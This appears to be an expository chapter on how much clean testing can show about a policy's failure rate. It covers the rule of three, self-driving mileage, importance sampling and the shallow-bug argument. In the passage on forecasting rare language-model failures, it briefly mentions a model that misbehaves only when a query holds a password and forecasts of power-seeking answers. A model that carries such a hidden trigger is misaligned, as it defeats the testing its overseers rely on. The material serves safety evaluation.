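Suppose an engineer finishes repairing a policy, draws 10,000 fresh starting states and runs the policy once from each without a failure. The policy may never fail, or it may fail too rarely for a failure to have appeared in 10,000 runs. More clean runs could not prove that it never fails, but they would lower the highest plausible failure rate.

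### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that one run fails. A run is clean with probability 1 − p, so if the runs are independent, n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have given a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

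Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, if a policy completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p, its chance of failure per run, is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs, p could still be as high as about three in 10,000. Showing that p is at most one in a million, at the same confidence level, takes about three million clean runs. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

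Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence" means a policy with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. This is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the failure rate is below the limit, but that probability also depends on how likely the different failure rates were before the test.

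### How long the policy will be in use

A policy with a failure rate of 0.0003 has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in its next 10,000 runs, since 1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. So a clean test cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a policy that is very likely to fail over the same number of runs in deployment.

That is the worst case the test allows, and the true rate may be much lower. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long the clean record is likely to continue. They show that for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a chance of

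t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of lasting a further time t. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50 per cent.

The number of trials should therefore depend on how much the policy will be used. Over N runs in deployment, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly Np when Np is small. If the operator accepts a chance q of any failure, p must be at most about q/N, and showing this takes about 3N/q clean trials. For example, if a delivery robot will make 100,000 trips in its lifetime and its owner accepts a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, the robot needs 30 million clean test trips, 300 times as many as it will make in use. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 9.9 million, which is still 99 times as many as it will make in use. But 10,000 clean trials may be enough for a policy that will be used 50 times, because even if p is at its upper limit, the chance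 of a failure is only 1.5 per cent.

Exposure also explains why some safety requirements look so extreme. Civil aviation commonly requires a system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board.

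### What has to be true of the trials

The rule of three holds only if the test runs come from the same distribution as the runs in deployment. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Even a modest difference between test and deployment in how often hard cases come up changes the chance of failure, p.

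The runs must also be independent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a monitor that repeatedly decides whether a self-driving car should carry on or brake. They warn that independence is at best an approximation here because successive decisions are linked. If a car makes 2,000 decisions on each of five drives, the record contains 10,000 decisions but only five sets of weather and traffic, so using n = 10,000 would make the limit far too low.

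The policy has to stay fixed during the test. If an engineer repairs it after run 9,000, the first 9,000 runs tested a different policy. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse the system could become. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the system for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

Failures must also be detected reliably. If a detector detects only half of them, a clean record limits the rate of *detected* failures to 3/n, and the true rate could be 6/n. Deciding what counts as a failure can also be hard. Salako and Muhammad observe that when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also find that records that count failures without distinguishing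 needless braking from failure to brake can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

Finally, the engineer has to decide in advance when to stop testing. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 runs, and an engineer dismisses each failure as a glitch and restarts the count until the policy completes 3,000 clean runs in a row. This takes about 19,000 runs on average, including about 19 failures. Reported alone, the final 3,000 runs would appear to show that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. The same method would eventually produce 3,000 clean runs in a row from a policy that fails ten times as often.

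A test can be designed to allow for looking at the results after every trial. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, consider a set of machines that each have an unknown chance of an unsafe result. After each trial, their test calculates how much more likely a machine's record would be at an unacceptable failure rate than at a better one, and discards the machine if this ratio reaches 1/α. A good machine then has at most a chance α of being discarded, however long the testing lasts. But the test never declares a machine safe, and a machine still in use may be an unsafe one that the test has not yet discarded.

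### Why a clean guided search gives no such limit

A fuzzer chooses runs that differ from ordinary use, and its earlier results affect what it tries later. The rule of three therefore does not apply to its runs, so even after 10,000 clean ones, the failure rate in deployment could be well above 0.0003. For example, a driving fuzzer might spend almost all its runs on icy roads because the car scores badly there. Clean runs would then be good evidence about ice but almost none about low sun on a dry road, which the car will meet far more often.

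A fuzzer may still be the better way to find bugs, as MDPFuzz was, on average, in Kang and colleagues' driving comparison. An engineer can use a fuzzer to find bugs, repair them, and freeze the policy before drawing random runs to estimate its failure rate.

### Aircraft software and a million years of testing

The most critical systems have safety requirements far stricter than clean trials can support. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy around the clock would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. The rule of three requires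 three times as much testing, with no failures.

Testing faster than real time would help if the system received few inputs. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the chance of failure per input must be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years. At one input an hour, the mission contains only ten inputs, and the expected wait falls to about 32 years. But flight control needs about ten inputs a second or more, and slower systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer. Engineers can now run far more simulated copies than Butler and Finelli imagined. A million copies would cut the 1.14 million years to just over a year, but the result would be the simulator's failure rate, not the aircraft's.

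Another hope was to measure how quickly a program improves as engineers remove bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. According to the fitted trend, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would almost never fail.

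Littlewood and Strigini report the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that requirements of one failure in a billion hours had prompted the discussions behind their 1993 paper. They concluded in that paper that engineers could not show that complex software met such requirements, even if it did.

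### How many miles a self-driving car must drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to cars. Human drivers in the United States had caused or been involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a failure and C the desired confidence, the number of clean miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

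With C = 0.95, this gives 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

At the time, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which succeeded that project, is now near or past Kalra and Paddock's figure. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reported a total of 271 million driverless miles as of September 2026, and *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) put the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter.

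The test requires 275 million miles without a fatality. With one fatality, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. The car and the driving conditions should also stay the same throughout, but developers usually update their cars during testing, as Zhao and colleagues note.

Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human fatality rate. At 50 million miles a quarter, that would take 44 years. The rates of more common events can be measured in far fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million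 autonomous miles. Waymo's rate is therefore based on about 64 crashes, enough to estimate it to within about 25 per cent, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a low crash rate doesn't establish a low death rate, since fatal crashes are rare and may have different causes.

Kalra and Paddock estimated that their 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. On a system-safety mailing list, the software engineering researcher Derek Jones called this calculation silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers, so they could not assume large numbers were already there. He compared the problem to certifying an airliner. Most types have low accident rates, but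 a regulator has to decide in advance whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

### What earlier evidence can add

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven as evidence. Before a car is tested on the road, its developers have also simulated it, tested its parts and perhaps proved some properties of its simpler safety systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the road tests. The earlier evidence informs a *prior*, a description of how likely each failure rate was before the road tests, which is then updated with their results.

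The prior is hard to choose. Assessors often pick a mathematically convenient curve, which may contain assumptions that nobody can justify. When a test finds no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires much less from the assessor. In their version, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious target ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate that any real car could achieve. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

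For a clean test, it is easy to see what that prior must be. If the car meets the target, the most pessimistic assumption is that it only just does so, with a rate of ε. If it misses the target, the most pessimistic assumption is a rate just above the acceptable limit p, because such a car is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is therefore at least

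θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the acceptable limit is the human fatality rate and the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer. The formula gives these distances for 95 per cent confidence:

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets its target | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong earlier evidence can thus reduce the driving required by three-quarters, while a sceptic needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make the required testing feasible when confidence is already relatively high. In the last row of the table, an assessor who starts at 95 per cent needs no road tests, so the conclusion depends entirely on whether that prior is right.

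Even 90 per cent prior confidence that a car meets its safety target is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n of its previous projects. If we start with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company would therefore need eight comparable cars that had all met the target to claim 90 per cent from its record alone, and confirming that each had met it would also take an enormous number of miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying partly on simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. Their basic calculation still assumes a constant failure rate, and the prior has to cover the whole car.

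Later work tries to use evidence as it arrives. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release cars in stages. A small fleet operates first, which limits the harm if the prior was too optimistic. If that fleet has a clean record, the record supports releasing a larger one. Other extensions carry over some of the evidence when a car changes, if there is reason to believe the change did not make it less safe.

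### Sampling failures more often than they occur

Engineers can also get more information from each trial by using *importance sampling*. They test dangerous conditions more often than they occur in deployment, then correct for this by giving each result a weight equal to the probability of its conditions in deployment divided by their probability in the test.

Suppose 1 per cent of a car's journeys are on ice, but an engineer makes half of 1,000 test journeys icy. Each icy journey has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If five icy journeys end in a crash and no other journey does, the estimated crash rate in deployment is 5 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 journeys would have included only about ten icy ones and probably no crash.

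The correction works only if the test can produce every kind of run that might fail. It also gives some results a large influence on the estimate. A dry journey in this test has a weight of 1.98, so a single crash on a dry road would raise the estimate about twentyfold. If none of the 1,000 journeys had crashed, the estimate would be zero, but the 500 dry journeys would support an upper limit of only about 0.6 per cent on the dry-road crash rate, which is weaker than the limit 1,000 ordinary journeys would give.

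Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used a neural network to decide which conditions to test more often. One of their policies, which had to keep a simulated human figure standing, failed about once in 110,000 runs. Failures this rare gave the network too few examples to learn from, so the researchers trained it on failures from earlier in the policy's training, when the figure fell more often. The network predicts the chance of a fall from the figure's starting position.

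Researchers first used the network only to find a failure. They drew many starting positions and ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk. For the standing figure, this took a median of 33 runs, compared with 110,000 for random testing. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the figure fall at least once, random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs, which is more than the policy's entire training. For a simulated racing car, the network found a failure in 5 runs instead of 1,000.

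Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding a failure, because the test has to sample every kind of failure instead of stopping at the first. Using the network's predictions for importance sampling, the team needed 15,000 runs to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. For the car, the figures were 750 and 11,000. Importance sampling therefore cut the number of runs by factors of 34 and about 14, much less than the median reductions of 3,100-fold and 198-fold for finding a failure.

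The method depends on the finished policy failing in much the same ways as it did earlier in training. If training has left the policy with a new weakness, the network may rate the dangerous starting positions as safe. The test will then seldom include them, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates only because they had also run the standing policy 20 million times and the driving policy 5 million times. An engineer with a real robot would not have those runs. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have since used importance sampling to test complete self-driving systems, but that such methods typically require detailed data or a validated simulation.

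When the model is known, engineers can sometimes calculate a limit on the failure rate without sampling. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider controllers whose commands sometimes fail, for example because a motor does not respond. Their method groups similar states together and calculates the highest possible chance of reaching a failure within k steps from each group. The result covers every starting state in the group, including ones that random trials would miss. But it holds only for those k steps, and only if the engineer has supplied the right fault probabilities. Bacci and Parker tested the method on two small problems, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum.

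### From a thousand queries to a deployment

Language models have an especially large gap between testing and use. Developers commonly test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at a larger scale from small tests in which no failures occurred.

They use the fact that a language model chooses its words at random, with probabilities that a developer can read. A query that produces a harmless answer today might produce a harmful one on one attempt in 10,000. If query i has a chance pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer from n queries is

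1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance, for example, the total chance is 63 per cent, even though no single query is dangerous. Often, though, most of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so the method predicts how high these will be in a larger sample:

1. Calculate p for every query in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
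3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a share of 1/n. This gives the score to expect from the most dangerous of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the highest values approaches one of three standard forms. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this plot.

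Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their test sizes and models, the share was 72 per cent. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, and the simpler method underestimated 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the new method.

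Most of these results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but a real answer could express the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers and searched them for a key word, and the forecasts were still accurate. They also had some success predicting which instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers in multiple-choice questions, though they caution that such answers might not match its behaviour elsewhere.

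The method gets more from a clean test than the rule of three does, because it measures how close each query came to a failure. But it assumes that the most dangerous queries in deployment continue the pattern of the ten most dangerous in the test. A model that misbehaves only when a query contains a certain password would break that pattern without warning. The forecasts also assume that users send queries like those in the test, whereas attackers change theirs when an attempt fails. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further, and Jones and colleagues could not check such a forecast because generating the real answers would have cost too much.

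## The argument that most bugs are shallow

Many teams lack the resources to run millions of random trials or to construct a proof that covers runs of unlimited length. Some of them defend a limited search by arguing that most bugs are *shallow*, meaning that they appear within a few steps of a starting state or in a small test case. If so, a team that searches every short run or every small case should find most of the bugs, even though its search proves nothing about longer runs or larger cases.

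### Why small cases might be enough

The argument comes from work on hardware and conventional software, where people who use bounded model checking have found that bugs often appear within a limited number of steps. Akintunde and colleagues cite this experience as a reason to check neural agents in a similar way. They present their collision-avoidance results as an example of how tractable it is to find shallow bugs in a faulty system.

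Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed a version of the argument about size instead of time, known as the *small scope hypothesis*. *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, by Coppit, Yang and colleagues, describes it as the claim that some small input is likely to reveal any given fault, so testing all inputs up to a small size limit (the "scope") will reveal a high proportion of faults.

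We have good reason to expect most bugs in ordinary programs to show up on small inputs. A program that sorts a list uses the same few lines of code for three items as for three million, so a mistake in those lines will usually affect a short list too. Small cases are also few enough to test completely, and a failure on a small case is easy to understand. When Coppit and colleagues found a suspicious result, they asked experts to work out the right answer by hand, which would have been much harder with large inputs.

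### Testing every small input

*An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, tested the idea on ten programs that store data in structures such as search trees and hash tables. A tool made 2,595 altered copies of these programs, each with a small mistake such as "<" in place of "≤" or one variable in place of another. The team ran each copy on every valid input up to a certain size and compared the results with the original program's.

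There are few enough small inputs to test them all. There are 15 search trees with at most three nodes that hold numbers from 1 to 3, so testing "remove" on each tree with each of the three numbers takes 45 inputs. With up to seven nodes and seven numbers, testing "add" and "remove" took 41,300 inputs, which an ordinary computer of the time generated and checked in about ten seconds.

With size limits of five to seven, the tests caught more than 90 per cent of the altered copies for eight of the ten programs, and 89 and 90 per cent for the other two. For one of those two programs, every uncaught copy that the team inspected behaved exactly like the original, so no test could have caught it. Testing every small input also often caught more altered copies than testing the same number of somewhat larger inputs chosen at random.

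One of the altered copies shows how sharply the result can depend on the size limit. To remove a number from a search tree, the program sometimes has to walk down a branch one node at a time. In the altered copy, every move of this walk leads to the same node. In trees with up to four nodes, the walk never needs more than one move, so the copy works correctly and a team that tested every such tree would find no bug. In one tree with five nodes, the walk needs two moves, and the copy loops forever.

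*Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) also reports diminishing returns from larger inputs. On 23 of 31 test programs, a medium size limit gave the best results. But each test had only 60 seconds, a timeout counted as a missed bug, and larger limits caused more timeouts, so larger inputs may have exposed more bugs than these results suggest. One program, for tic-tac-toe, had no valid inputs until the tests included arrays of length 9, so a search with a smaller limit would finish without finding a bug because it had tested nothing.

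Coppit and colleagues tried the method on a larger program, Galileo, which estimates how likely a system is to fail from a diagram of how its parts can fail. NASA was using Galileo on the International Space Station project. In about a week, they tested it on all diagrams with up to five elements and no additional constraints, about 250,000 in total. They found eight faults in Galileo, three in its specification, and three in the simpler program they used to check its answers. In one case, Galileo treated a system as broken when it still had a working spare part. Nobody had noticed, probably because few people had drawn such a diagram and the wrong answer looked plausible.

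The team had hoped to check the six-element diagrams, partly because a known difficult case has six elements. But the program took two minutes to check each one, and the whole set would have taken 355 years. That implies about 93 million diagrams, more than 350 times as many as for five elements. The team also knew from earlier work that some complications arise only with 15 or more elements. They concluded that finding no faults would not let them rule out any class of faults or quantify the chance of failure.

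### Failures that reached users

Deliberate mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing or processing data across many computers. For each failure, they worked out the smallest number of computers and input events needed to cause it. Input events include writing a file, changing a setting and losing contact with a computer.

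| Number needed | Share of failures, by input events | Share of failures, by computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 37% |
| 2 or fewer | 73% | 84% |
| 3 or fewer | 90% | 98% |

One failure involves three events. First, a user uploads a block of data, which the system stores on one computer as version 100 and queues for copying. The user then adds to the block, making it version 101, but the queue still lists version 100. Finally, a second computer joins, and the system sends the first a request to copy version 100 to the second. The first computer no longer has that version and rejects the request, so the block never gets a backup copy.

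These results are strong evidence that a few events can trigger a serious bug, because all 198 failures had escaped the developers' own tests. They also show why those events can be hard to find. The order of events mattered in 88 per cent of the failures that needed several, and many events had to have particular details, such as a write to one specific block. If a tester can choose among 1,000 events at each step, there are a billion possible sequences of three.

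### How many conditions have to coincide

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions must hold at once for a failure to occur. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. No failure needed more than six conditions, and most needed only one or two.

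If this holds generally, testers need far fewer tests. A device with 20 settings, each with 10 values, has 10²⁰ combinations. Suppose the tester only wants to cover every combination of values within each group of four settings. There are 4,845 such groups, each with 10,000 combinations, or 48,450,000 in all. But a single test sets all 20 settings, so it covers one combination from every group. At least 10,000 tests are therefore needed, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that 20,000 might be enough in practice.

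*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, calls tests of all combinations of four to six settings "effectively exhaustive". It qualifies this with "within reason" and says the tests are not guaranteed to find every defect.

Kuhn and colleagues note two limits that matter more for learned policies. The method assumes that each setting has few values, or that the tester can sort the values into groups that the software treats alike. It may also work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. A policy usually receives continuous measurements and acts repeatedly, so both limits are a concern. The closest case in their comparison is an expert system that planned operations for a NASA spacecraft without human help. Tests of all pairs of values found over 80 per cent of the bugs in two categories of planning errors, but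 only about half of those in the system's engine and interfaces.

### When random programs first fail

Pérez-Acle measured depth directly, by recording the step at which each unsafe program first performed the forbidden operation. He generated 200,000 random programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent of the 2.2 million programs were unsafe, and at every length at least half of the unsafe ones failed by step 6.

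Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. If about 1.6 per cent of the longest programs are unsafe, a program that passes the 8-step test still has about a 1 in 200 chance of being unsafe, and one that passes the 32-step test has about a 1 in 30,000 chance.

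This is the best quantitative support for the argument, but the required horizon grows with the program. The 8-step test missed no unsafe programs with 4 instructions. To catch 99 per cent of unsafe programs, a test needed 3 steps for programs with 4 instructions and 21 steps for those with 24. Pérez-Acle proves that, for any fixed horizon, some programs will fail only after the test ends if program size is unlimited. The data therefore provide no estimate of the horizon that a network with a million weights would need.

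Two features of the experiment also favour early failures. The programs could load only the numbers 0 to 7, so a simple countdown from the largest number ends in fewer than 20 steps. A program that could load 1,000,000 could delay its failure by a million steps or more without being much longer. Pérez-Acle also left out programs whose safety he could not determine. These could include programs that would have failed after their simulations ended, and they would not count as misses.

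### Bugs that need a long run

Some bugs appear only when a program reaches a capacity limit. If a program stores incoming messages in a buffer with room for 5,000, and the bug is in the code that handles a full buffer, no test with 100 messages can reveal it. Yuan and colleagues found a similar failure in the Redis database, which hung when the number of connections passed a limit of over 1,000. To catch such bugs, programmers often shrink the buffer for the test so that ten messages fill it.

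That remedy is less reliable for a learned policy. If the 100-unit tank held only 60 units and the level still rose by 0.1 per step, the tank would overflow at step 101, and the 200-step check would catch it. But a policy trained only on a 100-unit tank may behave differently in a smaller one, so either tank might overflow when the other does not.

The tank also shows that a bug can be shallow, in the sense that it occurs in a very simple system, and still take many steps to appear. The tank has one starting state, one changing quantity and one cause of failure, but it takes 501 steps to fail because the level drifts so slowly. A small positioning error that builds up, or a battery that loses slightly more charge on each trip than it regains, would also cause a failure only after many steps.

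Bugs that take many steps to trigger also occur in systems that experts have tested heavily. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* describes one in the design of DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. A particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data, and the shortest such sequence had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews, long stress tests and tests with simulated network faults had all missed it. An engineer found it by writing a precise model of the design and searching the model exhaustively on a cluster of ten machines.

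The way policies are trained is another reason to expect late failures. Developers who train a policy by trial and error usually divide its experience into episodes with a maximum length. If every episode ends after 1,000 steps, the policy is never penalised for what it would do at step 1,001. In deployment it may run for days and reach states that no training episode lasted long enough to reach. A check that also stops after 1,000 steps would miss any failure that starts in those states.

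### Which bugs get counted

A tool that examines ten steps can find only bugs that appear within ten steps. Suppose a policy has 50 bugs, of which 20 appear within ten steps and 30 only after a thousand. The tool will report at most 20 bugs, all of them shallow, and anyone who relies on its reports will conclude that bugs are usually shallow. This objection applies to the experience with bounded model checking and to the results of Eliyahu and colleagues, who found violations after one or two decisions in their three policies but never completed a check deeper than ten.

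A bug's depth also depends on the starting state. Akintunde and colleagues started their aircraft close to the failure zone, and at one rate of descent the violation came at second 3. Had they started the same flight ten seconds earlier, it would have come at second 13, more than twice as deep as their longest check. Starting close to danger is a sensible way to find bugs, but the depths it gives are a poor estimate of how long the bugs would take to appear from an ordinary start.

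This problem affects the other studies less, though none avoids it entirely. Marinov and colleagues knew how many mistakes they had introduced, so they could count the ones the tests missed. But the mistakes were all small edits, and a misunderstanding of the whole task might behave differently. Yuan and colleagues studied failures found by users rather than by a bounded tool, but they included only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved, which leaves out any that nobody could explain.

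The event counts also rely on hindsight. More than half of the failures involved starting a service, and about a quarter of these occurred on systems that had been running for a long time. In one database, for example, a service starts only when a table outgrows a set size. A developer who understands the bug can force the service to start and reproduce the failure in a few events, but someone who doesn't know about the bug may have to wait for the table to grow.

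Missing records are a serious weakness in the medical-device data that Kuhn and colleagues cite. Of 342 recalls, only 109 had enough information to count the conditions, and 106 of those needed at most two. Depending on the other 233, the share of all recalls that needed at most two could be anywhere from 31 to 99 per cent. The missing cases may well be the harder ones. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff report in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* that bugs which are difficult to reproduce seem to involve more interacting factors, and these bugs probably also have the least complete reports.

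A search that was not limited to a small number of steps found the DynamoDB bug. This one case can't show how common 35-step bugs are, but it does show that expert reviewers and conventional tests can miss them. If other teams use only those methods, their records will contain few bugs of this kind even if their systems contain many.

### A shallow bug can be rare

A failure's depth is the number of steps before it occurs, and its rarity is how seldom it occurs. Suppose a policy fails after two steps, but only from one starting state in a billion. A team that tries 10,000 random starts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the failure, and longer runs will not help. The overflow at step 501 is deep but happens on every run, so a single run of 501 steps will find it.

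The small scope hypothesis concerns exhaustive search of small cases. A solver that covers every starting state for two steps would find even a one-in-a-billion failure within those steps, provided it finished, whereas a fuzzer that tries 10,000 short runs would almost certainly miss it. A team that has only sampled short runs therefore can't justify its clean result just by saying that most bugs are shallow. It also needs evidence that most bugs are common enough for its sample to hit.

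Solvers cannot handle large policies, so a team that checks one can usually test only a sample of cases. Cascioli and colleagues found that fuzzing alone usually did as well as fuzzing combined with verification. This is encouraging, but the result is about how easily a search finds failures and doesn't show whether those failures were shallow or deep.

Heavy use also makes rare failures happen regularly. Amazon's storage service S3 was handling up to 1.1 million requests per second when the engineers wrote their account. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request happens about every 15 minutes. The engineers say that people are bad at estimating how likely "extremely rare" combinations of events are, and that they had seen many combinations at least as complicated as the one behind the DynamoDB bug occur in practice.

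### What the remaining bugs can do

Even if a search finds most bugs, the policy may still be unsafe, because one remaining bug is enough to make it so. Suppose the search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each bug, independently of the others. If the policy has ten bugs, the chance that the search misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

The surviving bug may also cause most of the failures. If nine shallow bugs each cause one failure in a million runs and one deep bug causes one in a thousand, fixing the nine removes 90 per cent of the bugs but less than 1 per cent of the failures. A search might instead find the frequent bug and miss nine that rarely cause failures. The percentage of bugs found therefore doesn't measure the share of failures removed.

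It also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Yuan and colleagues classed 48 of their 198 failures as catastrophic because they affected all or most users. Of these, 98 per cent could be reproduced with no more than three computers, the same share as for failures in general, so by this measure worse failures were no harder to reproduce. Simple tests of error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures, but about 20 of the 48 would have remained.

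### From hand-written code to learned policies

Bugs in ordinary software are likely to be shallow mainly because the same lines of code handle small and large cases. A neural network also uses the same weights to produce every action, but an action that is right in one region of states may be wrong in another where the training data were thin. How many steps it takes to reach such a region depends on the environment as much as on the network.

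It is also unclear what would count as a small input to a learned policy. A tree can have three nodes or three million, but a driving policy built to take 66 numbers always receives 66. Testing only the values 0 and 1 would not cover the values in between the way testing short lists largely covers long ones. For the same reason, a tester can't safely sort a network's inputs into groups and test one from each, unless something else shows that the network treats every input in a group alike.

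Training may also remove the shallow, common failures first. A policy that often crashes in its first ten steps earns little reward, so training tends to correct it. Failures that occur once in a million episodes, or that would occur only after an episode ends, have little or no effect on training. The bugs left in a well-trained policy could therefore be rarer and deeper than those in a new program. Yuan and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, though, because the five systems they studied still had failures triggered by short sequences of events after years of testing and use.

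The argument may suit policies better than programs in one respect. Many policies choose an action from the current state alone, so a short check can find a deep failure if it starts from a wider set of states, as it did for the tank that started at 85. Widening the set can also cause false alarms.

### Data that would settle it

The studies of ordinary software suggest how to find out whether policies have mostly shallow bugs. Researchers would need a large collection of policies, trained in the usual way for many tasks and chosen without regard to whether they fail. Choosing policies because a fuzzer had already found failures in them would repeat the selection problem.

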